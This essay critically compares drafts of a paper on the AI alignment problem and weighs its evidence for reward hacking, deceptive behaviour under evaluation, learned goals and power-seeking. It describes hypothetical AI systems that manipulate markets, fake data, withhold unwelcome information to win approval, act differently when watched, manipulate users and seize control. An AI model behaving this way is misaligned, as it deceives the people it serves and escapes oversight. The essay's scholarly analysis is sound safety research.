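Three hypothetical cases appear in both texts. In August, Ngo described policies that had learned to value profitable trades, compelling scientific results or high user engagement, and that might therefore manipulate markets, falsify data or design addictive apps. He called each case an example of a policy learning an undesirable goal. In v3, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann keep the misbehaviour but no longer say what the policies value. They write, for example, that a policy rewarded for making money on the stock market "might gain the most reward via illegal market manipulation". The cases now illustrate reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour, rather than undesirable goals.

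The proceedings text describes the behaviour more specifically, with details such as spoofing (placing trading orders with the intent to cancel them) and p-hacking (analysing data in different ways until a result looks statistically significant).

This edit changes what the examples can support. An auditor can find faked data without knowing anything about a network's insides, but the claim that the network values compelling results needs further evidence. A policy might fake data out of habit, because faking earned reward on similar tasks, and never do anything comparable elsewhere. In the August version, the goal was part of the example, so accepting the example meant accepting the goal. In v3, the step from repeated reward hacking to a lasting goal needs a separate argument, and a critic can reject that step while accepting everything about reward hacking.

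The Effective Altruism Forum post had a fourth example, missing from v1, in which a policy trained to talk to people might learn to value their approval and then withhold unwelcome information. A similar example appears in v3, where the policy's goal is to make people believe that it has behaved well. The authors use this example to illustrate a learned goal, and they link it to supervisors who consistently reward the wrong thing.

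### How far the new evidence reaches

v3 adds a solid result on ordinary reward hacking alongside the claw experiment. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that would score well with a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. The summaries improved at first, then got worse as the model overfitted to the reward model.

There is much less evidence for the deceptive kind. The authors cite digital organisms, studied by Wilke and colleagues in 2001, that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. They call this a precursor, which seems right, because their definition requires a policy that predicts what its supervisors will notice, and evolution can favour organisms that respond to some feature of the test without knowing what a test is.

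For situational awareness, the authors cite Jonas Degrave, who asked ChatGPT to output the source code at its own web address. ChatGPT invented code that called a large language model with properties similar to its own. They conclude only that ChatGPT had seen enough about OpenAI to infer something plausible about an OpenAI web page. It could have made the same guess about another company's website, and the example doesn't show a policy using knowledge of its own training to earn more reward.

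The longest list concerns internally-represented goals. Ngo had already cited Arthur Guez and colleagues' evidence that networks can learn to plan. v3 specifies that these were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, and adds that such networks could handle harder tasks than they had trained on. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, including "king safety", which programmers had hand-coded into the chess engine Stockfish. Daniel Freeman and colleagues found that models trained purely by reinforcement learning learned to predict the outcomes of actions as a by-product.

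The chess concepts show a network representing features of its environment, which is the first condition of the definition. Freeman's models made predictions, which is part of the second. Kevin Meng and colleagues used the most direct method on the list. They edited a language model's weights to change particular facts and found that its answers changed consistently across many prompts. Knowing a fact is different from favouring an outcome, but a similar experiment on a represented outcome could test the third condition. Nothing on the list shows one favoured outcome guiding a network's choices across many different tasks.

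The authors call how far existing networks have such goals "an important open question". This is more cautious than Ngo's view in August that most existing policies mainly followed heuristics. But they then assume that policies will acquire such goals as they become more capable. They argue that planning uses limited data efficiently and helps with many tasks, so developers will build networks capable of it and training will favour it. This assumption is plausible, but the 2022 experiments only partly support it, and the rest of the paper depends on it.

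### The defence of "pre-formal conjectures"

The authors expected readers to find all this too speculative. Near the start of v3, they concede that existing systems don't clearly demonstrate many of their concepts, or show only "precursors" of them. They call their claims about these concepts pre-formal conjectures and give three reasons to take them seriously.

The authors start from the gap between what networks can do and what people understand about them. Engineers can make a bridge safe because they know the principles that govern it, but nobody has a comparable way of verifying a large network, so people must rely more on informal reasoning. The authors hope this is temporary, as it was for energy, evolutionary fitness and computation, which scientists discussed informally before formalising them. Ngo had used the same three concepts in August to defend his loose definition of AGI.

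They also argue that larger networks often acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, such as learning a new task from examples in a prompt. Deceptive reward hacking, goals and power-seeking might likewise emerge later, even if nobody can observe them yet.

Their last reason is that far more intelligent AI may come soon after human-level AGI. Networks can grow and quickly incorporate better algorithms, including ones that AIs discover, whereas biology limits the human brain. If people wait for clear evidence, they may not have time to act on it.

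These are good reasons for studying the problem early, but they do little to show that the authors have described it correctly. The historical comparison leaves out informal concepts that scientists later abandoned, such as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. The point about emergence applies equally to desirable properties, such as a better understanding of what people mean. The argument about time depends on a forecast of very rapid progress. The authors' work on definitions helps their case more, because a conjecture that researchers can test may eventually stop being pre-formal.

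### A more neutral voice

The main claim is weaker than it was in August. Ngo had written that, without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable for humans, but the three authors write that AGIs "could learn to" do so. They use "we speculate" for two claims, that power-seeking policies would earn high reward in training and that such policies could gain enough power to threaten humanity. But they still call misaligned AGIs in control of key levers of power an existential threat.

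v3 is also more even-handed about how AGIs might gain control. In August, Ngo worried most about technological power, whereas v3 describes two routes. In one, AI assistants manipulate their users and take over more and more decisions, until they effectively run large organisations. In the other, AGIs design new weapons and gain access to the facilities for making them. v3 also notes that many researchers worry mainly about gradually losing control to millions or billions of AGI copies. As early signs, it mentions users who feel romantically attached to the chatbot Replika, and a drug-discovery AI that people repurposed to design chemical weapons. These examples show what AI can do or what people will do with it, but neither involved an AI seeking power.

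Ngo's ranking of research problems has gone as well. In August he had urged researchers to give priority to the later phases. In its place, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann briefly survey four fields:

- **Specification** covers better ways of rewarding models, including AI assistants that help people find faults in a model's answers. Results so far had been mixed.
- **Goal misgeneralization** had received less work. Researchers were searching for inputs that provoke misbehaviour and developing ways to inspect and modify the concepts inside networks.
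- **Agent foundations** is theoretical work on agents that, unlike idealised ones, may meet copies of themselves or interfere with their own training.
- **AI governance** includes the problem of getting all the relevant laboratories and countries not to sacrifice safety in a race, which the authors compare to regulating climate change.

The governance paragraph changed the most. In August, Ngo knew of no plausible proposal for preventing the deployment of misaligned AGIs. The authors now list tools that could make cooperation easier, such as tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips and ways for a developer to prove facts about a training run without revealing its code or data. They don't claim these would be enough. In their conclusion, they acknowledge significant disagreement about how promising the research directions are and leave the choice among them to the reader.
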